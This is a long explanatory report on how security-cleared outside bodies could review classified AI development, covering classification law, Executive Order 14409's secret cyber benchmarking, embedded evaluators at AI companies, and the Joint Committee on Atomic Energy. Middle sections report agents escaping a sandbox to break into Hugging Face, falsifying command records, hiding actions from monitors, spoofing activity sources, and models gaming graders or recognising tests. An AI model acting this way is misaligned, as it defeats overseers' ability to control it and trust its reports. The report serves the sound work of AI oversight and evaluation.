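# Independent Safety Review of Classified AI Development by Security-Cleared Outside Bodies

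## Secret programmes and what outside review of them requires

In an independent safety review of classified AI development, people who hold security clearances but do not answer to the programme examine secret government work on advanced artificial intelligence. American governments have allowed similar outside reviews since the 1940s, letting committees, scientists and boards examine nuclear weapons work, military research and spaceflight. The reviewers' powers and results have varied widely.

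When AI is developed openly, much of the scrutiny comes from people with no official oversight role. Academic researchers test released models for dangerous behaviour, journalists talk to staff, and customers complain. A secret programme loses nearly all of this scrutiny. Outsiders need the government's permission to know about the work before they can ask whether it is safe, and the rules for that permission determine much of what they can do as reviewers.

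### How secrecy shuts people out

Congress has legislated on parts of the American classification system, but presidents have more regularly set the rules by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The main text is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed and which the Energy Department's regulations still cited in July 2026. Under it, officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The subjects they may classify include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, which easily cover an advanced AI model.

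A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may receive secrets up to a stated level. To see a particular secret, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which means that whoever holds the secret judges that the person's task requires it. The order defines need-to-know more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a determination "within the executive branch" that someone requires specific information for a "lawful and authorized governmental function".

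That definition matters more to a would-be reviewer than the clearance does. A scientist with a Top Secret clearance from an earlier job is not entitled to see a secret AI project, because assessing its safety is not a governmental function until a law or an official makes it one. A critic also can't get cleared first and find a task later, since agencies must establish a need for access before they start clearance procedures. The officials who decide what the reviewer needs to see belong to the same branch of government as the people under review, and often to the same agency, which can also revoke a clearance.

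A special access programme is a secret programme with its own access list, which excludes even most people who hold the right clearance. Unless the President authorises someone else, only six senior officials (among them the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence) or their principal deputies can create one. They may do so only where a statute requires it or where they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules will not protect it. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, has a right of access to these programmes. But an agency head can restrict that access to the office's director and one employee or, for the most sensitive programmes, to the director alone. Although one person may be able to check whether a programme's paperwork is in order, it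 is hard to see how one person could check a frontier AI model.

Legislators get only a little more. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of Congress and wait 30 days before beginning a special access programme. The same statute provided for annual reports on these programmes, but the Secretary of Defense could leave out sensitive details and give them only to the chairman and ranking minority member of each committee, at most twelve people in all. A note in the Code lists the annual reports as ended on 31 December 2021. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets looser rules for the agency that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. Its administrator may waive both the advance notice and the wait, telling only the chairmen and ranking members.

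Ordinary information is open until an official classifies it, but some nuclear information is secret from the start. The Atomic Energy Act's category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has since removed from the category. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits this description counts as secret from its creation until an Energy Department official rules on it. The category can include work that was not done for the government, but the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must then make the determination personally and in writing. In the *Progressive* case of 1979, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of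 Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* mentions, the government tried to stop the publication of hydrogen bomb design information that a private researcher, Howard Morland, had gathered.

Most AI work has no such status. The 2009 order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A company that trains a model with its own money for its own customers may guard it as a trade secret, but officials cannot classify it under that order. A model trained on weapons data might be an exception, since it could contain Restricted Data. AI work would therefore probably become classified through a contract, a purchase or some form of government control, unless Congress passed a law for AI like the one for nuclear information. A contract would be useful to a reviewer because its terms could include access for outsiders.

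Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment, so the rules already forbid the abuse that matters most here. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office can require an agency to declassify information it classified in breach of the order, though the agency can appeal to the President. But the director must first learn of the breach. Only people with authorised access can formally challenge a classification decision, and the order gives nobody a right to sue the government over it. An agency that classified a failed safety test to hide it would break the rule, but the people best placed to notice would be its own employees.

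### What a cleared external review body is

A cleared external review body is a group outside a secret programme's chain of command whose members have the security clearances to examine and judge the programme. Several other kinds of overseer look similar, and an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a secret laboratory is training a new model that misleads its operators in some tests.

The laboratory's own safety staff would learn of a fault first and know the most about it, but they work for the manager who wants the model finished. An inspector general, who investigates waste, fraud and misconduct from inside the agency, might ask whether anyone had falsified the test records, but would not normally decide whether training should go on. An auditor would compare the laboratory's procedures with a set standard, and if the standard did not cover deception by the model, the laboratory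 could pass. A regulator could forbid further training until someone fixed the fault, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a reactor.

The external review body contributes judgement. Its members examine the evidence, including evidence that no standard covers, and report their conclusions. Review bodies differ greatly in how much force their opinions carry. Some can oblige an official to reply, but most cannot stop the work they review.

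The members of any such body are outsiders in a weaker sense than a university laboratory testing a public model, because the government clears them and may well appoint and pay them too. The definition requires only that they be outside the programme's chain of command.

### Classified frontier AI, proposed and real

A classified frontier AI effort is the development of the most capable AI models under government secrecy, whether by an agency or by companies working for one. At one extreme, a government laboratory employs the researchers, owns the computers and trains the model. At the other, a company keeps its public business while training a model for an agency in a guarded part of its building, and its staff may not discuss that model. The definition excludes ordinary commercial secrecy, because a company can give access to any evaluator it likes. It also excludes an agency's secret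 use of a commercial model on a classified network, because outsiders can still test the commercial model.

The best-known call for a national project came in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first key recommendation from the commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating", the Pentagon label that moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Two commissioners were still promoting the plan when Axios (2025) interviewed them the following February. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project,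 the recommendation contains nothing about secrecy. It covers funding and priority, and Congress could carry it out openly or in secret.

In *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers moved to a secure location. He expected a joint venture of AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than literal nationalisation. He called his main claim descriptive, but he also thought the project necessary because he believed start-ups could neither keep their models from Chinese spies nor be trusted to slow down for safety. He left open how the checks and balances would work, remarking that scarcely anyone had thought about it, but suggested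 that the project's key officials should need Senate confirmation.

The critics object on different grounds. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, argued in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) that the goal itself is a mistake. He said that a system better than humans at all cognition would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself and would escape any control that anyone now knows how to build. He called the race for it a "suicide race". A journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter criticised the commission's evidence as "threadbare".

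In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, accept the goal of such a project but reject its secrecy. They argue that AGI will resemble a general-purpose technology more than a single weapon, so a country gains most by spreading it through the economy. Secret, militarised development, they argue, would destroy the public trust this requires. Their model is the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

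Cleared outside review does little to answer Tegmark's objection. If nobody can control such a system, reviewers can only report that and hope somebody stops work on it. Review addresses the worry about trust more directly, provided the public has some reason to trust the reviewers.

By late 2026 no American agency had publicly acknowledged a classified programme to develop AI. The government has acknowledged secret testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2026) set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of companies' models. Contractors also speak openly of "classified AI environments", as a manager at Accenture Federal Services did in ChinaTalk's *The Manhattan Project, Take Two*, an interview that his employer sponsored, but such environments may be used to run AI without developing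 it. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to *Трамп объявил о создании «Сил сверхразведки»* (2026), a report in the Russian daily Moskovsky Komsomolets, its job is to coordinate federal efforts, which does not amount to building models.

The lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way. The Pentagon could privately notify the defence committees of a new special access programme, wait the required 30 days and begin it without much change to the public record.

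### Six tests for a reviewer

A body that is to judge such an effort needs six qualities, and past bodies have commonly had some without the others.

The first requirement is timely access to the information that matters. Congress as a body lacked this access during the Second World War, when, as Aschenbrenner notes in *Situational Awareness*, neither it nor even the Vice President knew about the Manhattan Project. Timeliness is especially difficult with AI because a model changes throughout its training, so a report on a spring version may be of little use by autumn.

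Competence means that reviewers can understand what they see. According to Aschenbrenner, the American uranium committee fell short of this in 1941, when it ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable for months. Competent review may be harder for AI than it was for nuclear physics. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the government started and ran the bomb project and understood its science, and calls AI the polar opposite. Much of the relevant expertise is now in the companies that reviewers would have to examine.

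That complicates independence, the requirement that a reviewer's judgement not depend on the people under review. The panel that hears appeals against classification decisions is a poor example of independence. Under the 2009 White House order, its members come largely from departments that classify information, and the President can change its decisions.

A review body has authority if it can compel others to answer its questions or halt their work. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission receives classified briefings but has no such power over Congress, which it advises. The 32 recommendations in its 2024 report were only for Congress to consider.

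Reporting means that reviewers can tell someone outside the programme what they found. Current federal testing of AI models does badly on this requirement. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework is confidential and neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results. A classified report to a congressional committee would meet the requirement without full publication, if the committee had the authority to act on it.

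Finally, the body must be durable, which means that nobody can deprive it of funding or leave its seats empty. Evidence of failures is often thin because such bodies tend to disappear quietly. For instance, the Energy Department's nuclear classification rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) still included the Openness Advisory Panel, but the outline and definitions of the rule that the department adopted in 2018 do not mention it.

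Four American bodies offer longer records to judge. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of senators and representatives, oversaw the nuclear programme from 1946 to 1977. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has studied technical questions for the government since 1960, many of them secret. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small federal agency created in 1988, reviews safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites and can issue formal recommendations that the Secretary of Energy must by law answer. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress established after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, advises the space agency on safety and also reports to Congress. The panel works mostly in the open, so the question is whether its design would still work in secret, when outsiders could not attend its meetings or read what it wrote.

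## How frontier AI is checked from outside today, openly and in secret

In June 2026, President Trump ordered secret federal testing of commercial AI models. The same year, the leading AI companies began letting private evaluators into their offices, partly on published terms. Neither arrangement covers a classified frontier AI effort, but the federal testing gives some idea of how officials would treat outside scrutiny of one, and the private evaluations give some idea of how much a reviewer would need to see.

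### Executive Order 14409, step by step

One section of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the testing scheme: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War (the administration's second title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to write a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks on which testers score a model, and here the tasks presumably include finding and exploiting flaws in software. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

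The NSA's director then makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The order is unclear about whether the director determines the threshold itself or whether a particular model exceeds it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes the second view, which fits the rest of the scheme better. Under her reading, the NSA both helps to write the standard and applies it, while under the other, its director makes the final decision on the standard. The order gives nobody outside the executive branch a vote on either question.

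The NSA also has a stake in the answer, because it may well use the models whose danger it judges. It is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, and a model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to spies as well as dangerous. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA probably has more of the relevant expertise than any other part of the government, but it is not very independent.

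Under a voluntary framework, a company may ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help officials choose those partners. The public may get the model after these partners do. The order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance, so officials cannot use it to stop a release.

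The Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary request from the same officials.

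Like the benchmarks, the framework for companies is confidential, CBS News reported. Officials must share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

Even without the secrecy, the scheme would be a poor check on a classified frontier AI effort. It measures cyber capability, so it would miss a model that misled its operators but had modest hacking skills. Its timetable also depends on a company's plan to release the model to others, which an agency building a model for its own use would not have.

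### The dispute over the secrecy

The order includes no reason for classifying the benchmarks. Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, opposes the secrecy but offers a reason for it. Adversaries who studied the benchmark could work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. That is a good reason to hide the tasks, which developers would also be tempted to train their models on if they were published. But it is a poor reason to hide the procedure, because an adversary would learn nothing about software flaws from knowing how many models the NSA had tested, how long each test took or who heard a company's objections.

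Hickok complains that almost nobody can check the results. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, and it leaves out the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Regulators who approve drugs or judge vehicle safety publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts can examine. Under the order, even engineers who built a model may not learn how officials judged it if they lack clearances.

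Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued federal agencies to get it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit on 3 September. Less than two weeks later the group had 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced the first 20 or so, which officials had almost entirely redacted. The pages showed very little except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that the group would continue the case and expected to agree a timetable for further releases very soon.

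The lawsuit may still make the procedure public, but probably not the benchmarks themselves, because the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified information. Suing over a programme the government had never acknowledged would be harder still, because an agency can sometimes refuse to confirm that it has records.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that members of Congress were also attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the White House and the companies worked on secret safety measures. That August, Congress began asking why the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, according to an Associated Press story that the Mexican outlet N+ carried in November.

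### The Commerce Department's testing centre

That centre used to be the closest thing the government had to an open evaluator. As the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, it tested companies' models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such test, of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped the centre's staff understand how the system worked. They found two new security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have given an intruder remote control of the systems the agent was using.

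The centre has since become less important. Its new name includes the word "superintelligence" and is abbreviated to CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. Hickok dates the end of its public reports to the days after Executive Order 14409, when news emerged that the administration had asked the centre to stop issuing them.

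Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals, told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear officials will change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. Either way, the centre has already failed the test of durability. Nobody abolished it, and on paper it still does the same job, but it lost its leaders and its public voice within a few months.

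The White House said that Trump had formally established Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a member. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the choice of Clayton and Michael showed that the administration was treating AI model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Trump has also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risks, which had been commissioned but not finished as of early November. Even a frank report will not settle Toh's complaint, because the president appoints the council and can decide what to do with its advice.

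### How outsiders came to work inside AI companies

Private evaluators, by contrast, have gained more access and published more. Until this year, most of them tested models remotely. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which lets testers send requests to a model without seeing the systems behind it. OpenAI supplied the finished model and a version without the usual safeguards, and let METR read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

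Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who run them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing of this kind comes too late and shows too little. According to the paper, a company may use a model internally long before release, and a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could do harm during that time, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's controls, which a tester using an API cannot see. Finally, models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

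In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This supports Apollo's first point, because testing the final version before release could not have caught it.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to internal models, data and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. By changing one setting, the evaluator could make an agent's activity appear to come from another source, so the monitors would probably miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This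 is perhaps the best single piece of evidence for embedded evaluation, because an outsider with only API access could not have changed the setting.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, ran two exercises at OpenAI in the summer. One examined the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluators planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six, working through about 1,300 transcripts of agent activity and 1.2 million entries on a message board the agents had used. They could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure directly. They used AI agents for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000, and those agents were often unreliable.

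The other exercise, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, tested OpenAI's monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who was escorted and used an OpenAI device that never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose that it had done so.

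In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration had not explained how it would oversee compliance. An auditor could regularly check whether a company keeps its own rules, which embedded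 evaluators do not do, but only if the company or the government writes rules precise enough to audit.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI has since put part of its pledge into contracts. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord.

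Each assessor has a different task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess OpenAI's alignment tests over six weeks from early December. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and correct training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

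ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with researchers and engineers. But each assessor gets only what OpenAI agrees it needs for its subject. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see relevant code, datasets and training-run results, and may query intermediate checkpoints, all within agreed limits on claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

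Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in more detail. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, along with the models' raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. The announcement states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publicly report what it requested and received. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

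Apollo and Transluce control their reports' conclusions, but OpenAI can control some of the evidence. It may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, it cannot print information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and both groups may explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, which is a real improvement on the summer's monitoring exercise.

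Critics have focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, via Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and it must be involved before the evaluators have a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of the assessors can read employees' Slack messages.

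Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the agreements with METR's October proposal that evaluators ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than this. Charnock and colleagues had recommended continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, but OpenAI's pilots for Apollo and Transluce end after four months and six weeks, respectively. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because they were voluntary, but observed that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

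OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group. Its caution is partly reasonable, because evaluators who sit among a company's engineers will overhear things unrelated to their work and could later take them to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, company devices and a waiting period before evaluators may join a rival, similar to the one-year restriction on certain senior American bank examiners. These measures protect the company's secrets without letting it choose whom evaluators interview. OpenAI's selection of interviewees is harder to defend, because it lets the company under review shape the evidence.

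### What an AI reviewer must see

These tests and failures show fairly clearly that a reviewer needs access to checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring logs, information about internal use, and staff who may speak freely.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Comparing checkpoints can show a reviewer when a bad behaviour appeared and what was happening in training then. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what an automated grader would reward over what users had asked for. A reviewer with only the last checkpoint might notice this behaviour but wouldn't see how it grew. The reviewer also needs the raw chain of thought and a version without safeguards, as METR had in June, because safeguards can hide what the model would do without them.

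Training data and records can show causes of a model's behaviour that testing may never reveal. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic found that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the content of a model's private reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful as a warning of problems, and a reader unaware of the error would trust it too much.

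Monitoring logs record what AI agents did and which of their actions set off an alarm. Reviewers need these logs but can't assume they are complete or accurate. OpenAI had reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1 per cent of internal activity, yet the monitors that read chains of thought did not run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood examined that incident and estimated that about 10 per cent of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, they found techniques that agents could use to falsify the record of their commands. A reviewer therefore has to test the live monitoring system as well as read its output, and trace some alarms to check whether a person dealt with them in time.

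Internal use means the work a developer gives its own models, and the computers, passwords and data it lets them use. A model is far more dangerous with access to its own training code than in a sealed test. Anthropic has said that only some of its internal agents work in sandboxes, sealed environments that limit what they can access. A reviewer would want to know which agents work outside sandboxes, what they are for and who approved this.

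Staff can tell a reviewer which documents to ask for. They know which alarms everyone ignores and which tests a team dropped because of a deadline, and they may have told their managers without effect. Employees will volunteer this only if it is safe. Three former OpenAI safety researchers criticised the November terms for making it easy for the company to hide what it wants. OpenAI had recently fired all three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in a safety collaboration with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, Mowshowitz is probably right that they will make other employees more careful about what they say to evaluators.

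A classified frontier AI effort could open its checkpoints to outside reviewers more easily than its training data or monitoring logs. Embedded evaluators already work in conditions similar to those in secret facilities, where visitors hand over their electronic devices and escorts accompany anyone without a clearance. A cleared reviewer could test checkpoints at a terminal in a locked room, which is one attraction of the proposal to use federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as assessors. FFRDCs are non-profit institutions, such as MITRE, that work mainly for a federal sponsor. Training data would be harder to open if it included intelligence reports or Restricted Data. Monitoring logs would be harder still, because a log of an agent's work records what somebody asked it to do and could be as secret as the task.

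Internal use would probably be the hardest to open to outside review. If an agency used its model to plan an intrusion into a foreign network, the operation might belong to a separate special access programme, closed to a reviewer cleared only for the AI project. The agency might use the same model in a dozen such operations, with a different official controlling access to each. Officials could offer a summary, but the reviewer would then rely on the people under review to describe the model's most dangerous uses.

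Frank conversation with staff would be nearly as hard to get in a secret programme. Even with written government authorisation, some employees would keep quiet, because losing a clearance can end a career in secret work and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. Reviewers would also have less leverage. Apollo and Transluce can tell the public when OpenAI turns them down, and OpenAI has a reputation to protect. In a secret programme, the refusal itself might be classified, and a reviewer could complain only to someone with a clearance and some power over the programme.

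## Access to secrets: the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

From 1946 to 1977, the 18 senators and representatives on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were outsiders who knew the secrets of the American nuclear programme and had real power over it. Their power began with an unusual legal right to be told what the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was doing, whether or not they asked. The AEC was the civilian agency that built the country's nuclear weapons and later licensed its power stations.

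### A right to be told

Most congressional committees have a right to ask for information in some form, but that helps only people who already know roughly what they are looking for. A reviewer of a secret programme needs the stronger right to be told, which puts the burden on whoever holds the secret. Suppose again that a secret laboratory's new model misleads its operators in some tests. A committee that can only ask might never hear of it, because its members don't know that the tests took place. If the laboratory is legally required to tell the committee, its managers break the law by keeping quiet.

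Section 15(b) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, which on a natural reading meant telling it about pending decisions as well as finished ones. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a history of the committee written for Congress in 2004, cites an earlier memorandum by Herbert Jasper, who thought the AEC might have ignored this requirement if it had appeared in a congressional resolution rather than a statute. The statute also established in advance that the committee had a need to know about everything the AEC did.

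In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department for all matters involving the development, use or application of atomic energy. Other agencies only had to supply any information on atomic energy that the committee requested.

Senator Stuart Symington's experience shows why the stronger right mattered. He had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years, yet the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept atomic weapons overseas. He therefore obtained a seat on the Joint Committee, which officials had to keep informed. Until he joined it in 1971, he did not know how many atomic weapons the military had, where they were or even how the Pentagon bought them.

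### How the committee worked

The Joint Committee's design may have come from wartime practice. The chairmen of the House and Senate committees on appropriations and military affairs knew about the Manhattan Project because they had to approve its hidden budget, but Congress as a whole did not. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal suggested in a 1961 study that this informal group of four was the model for the Joint Committee. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had also argued, about an earlier Senate committee on atomic energy, that the executive branch would more readily trust a small group with secrets.

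The Joint Committee had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of each nine from one party. Members could serve indefinitely, and a seat did not count against the Senate's limits on committee assignments, so turnover was low and members had time to learn a difficult subject. The committee had about 20 staff, while the 1946 rules gave most standing committees four professionals and six clerks. It could also use the AEC's staff, information and facilities.

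All bills mainly about atomic energy went to the Joint Committee, and no other permanent joint committee of modern times has had the power to send legislation to the floor. Its members also negotiated the compromise when the House and Senate passed different versions of one of its bills. The committee could classify information that originated within it, and it alone in Congress had access to much of the Restricted Data, the nuclear information that is secret from its creation. The rest of Congress therefore had little basis for disagreeing with it. When its members agreed, Congress almost always followed them, even against the president.

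The committee gained control over the AEC's money more slowly. An authorisation is a law that permits an agency to run a programme, while a separate appropriation supplies the money. The AEC began with a permanent authorisation, so it did not need a new one each year. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required authorisation for new construction and land purchases, and Congress widened the requirement in 1957 and extended it to all the agency's activities in 1963. From 1955 the committee wrote an authorisation bill every year. Its senators also held the hearings on the president's nominees to the AEC. In 1958 they agreed to confirm John McCone as chairman only after he gave assurances that he shared the committee's view of how to run the agency.

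The Joint Committee was fairly passive until 1949, and its members learned to use their powers in the 1950s. A new AI committee with the same statute might also need several years to become effective, which is a long time in AI development.

### The legislative veto and what *Chadha* removed

From 1951, the AEC had to send the committee any plan to exchange restricted atomic data with another country, and then wait until Congress had been in session for 30 days. Congress later applied similar rules to cooperation agreements, some classification decisions, long-term electricity contracts and certain payments to contractors.

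The Congressional Research Service describes these rules as legislative vetoes. Strictly, a legislative veto lets one or both chambers cancel an executive action through a resolution that the president cannot reject. Some of the committee's rules only imposed waiting periods, but these gave its members time to block a plan. They seldom had to, because officials knew that the committee could make trouble, so they consulted it early and frequently changed their plans.

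In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not let Congress overturn an executive decision by resolution alone. Congress must pass a bill, which the president may sign or veto. The Joint Committee had been abolished six years earlier, so the ruling matters mainly to anyone who wants to set up a similar committee.

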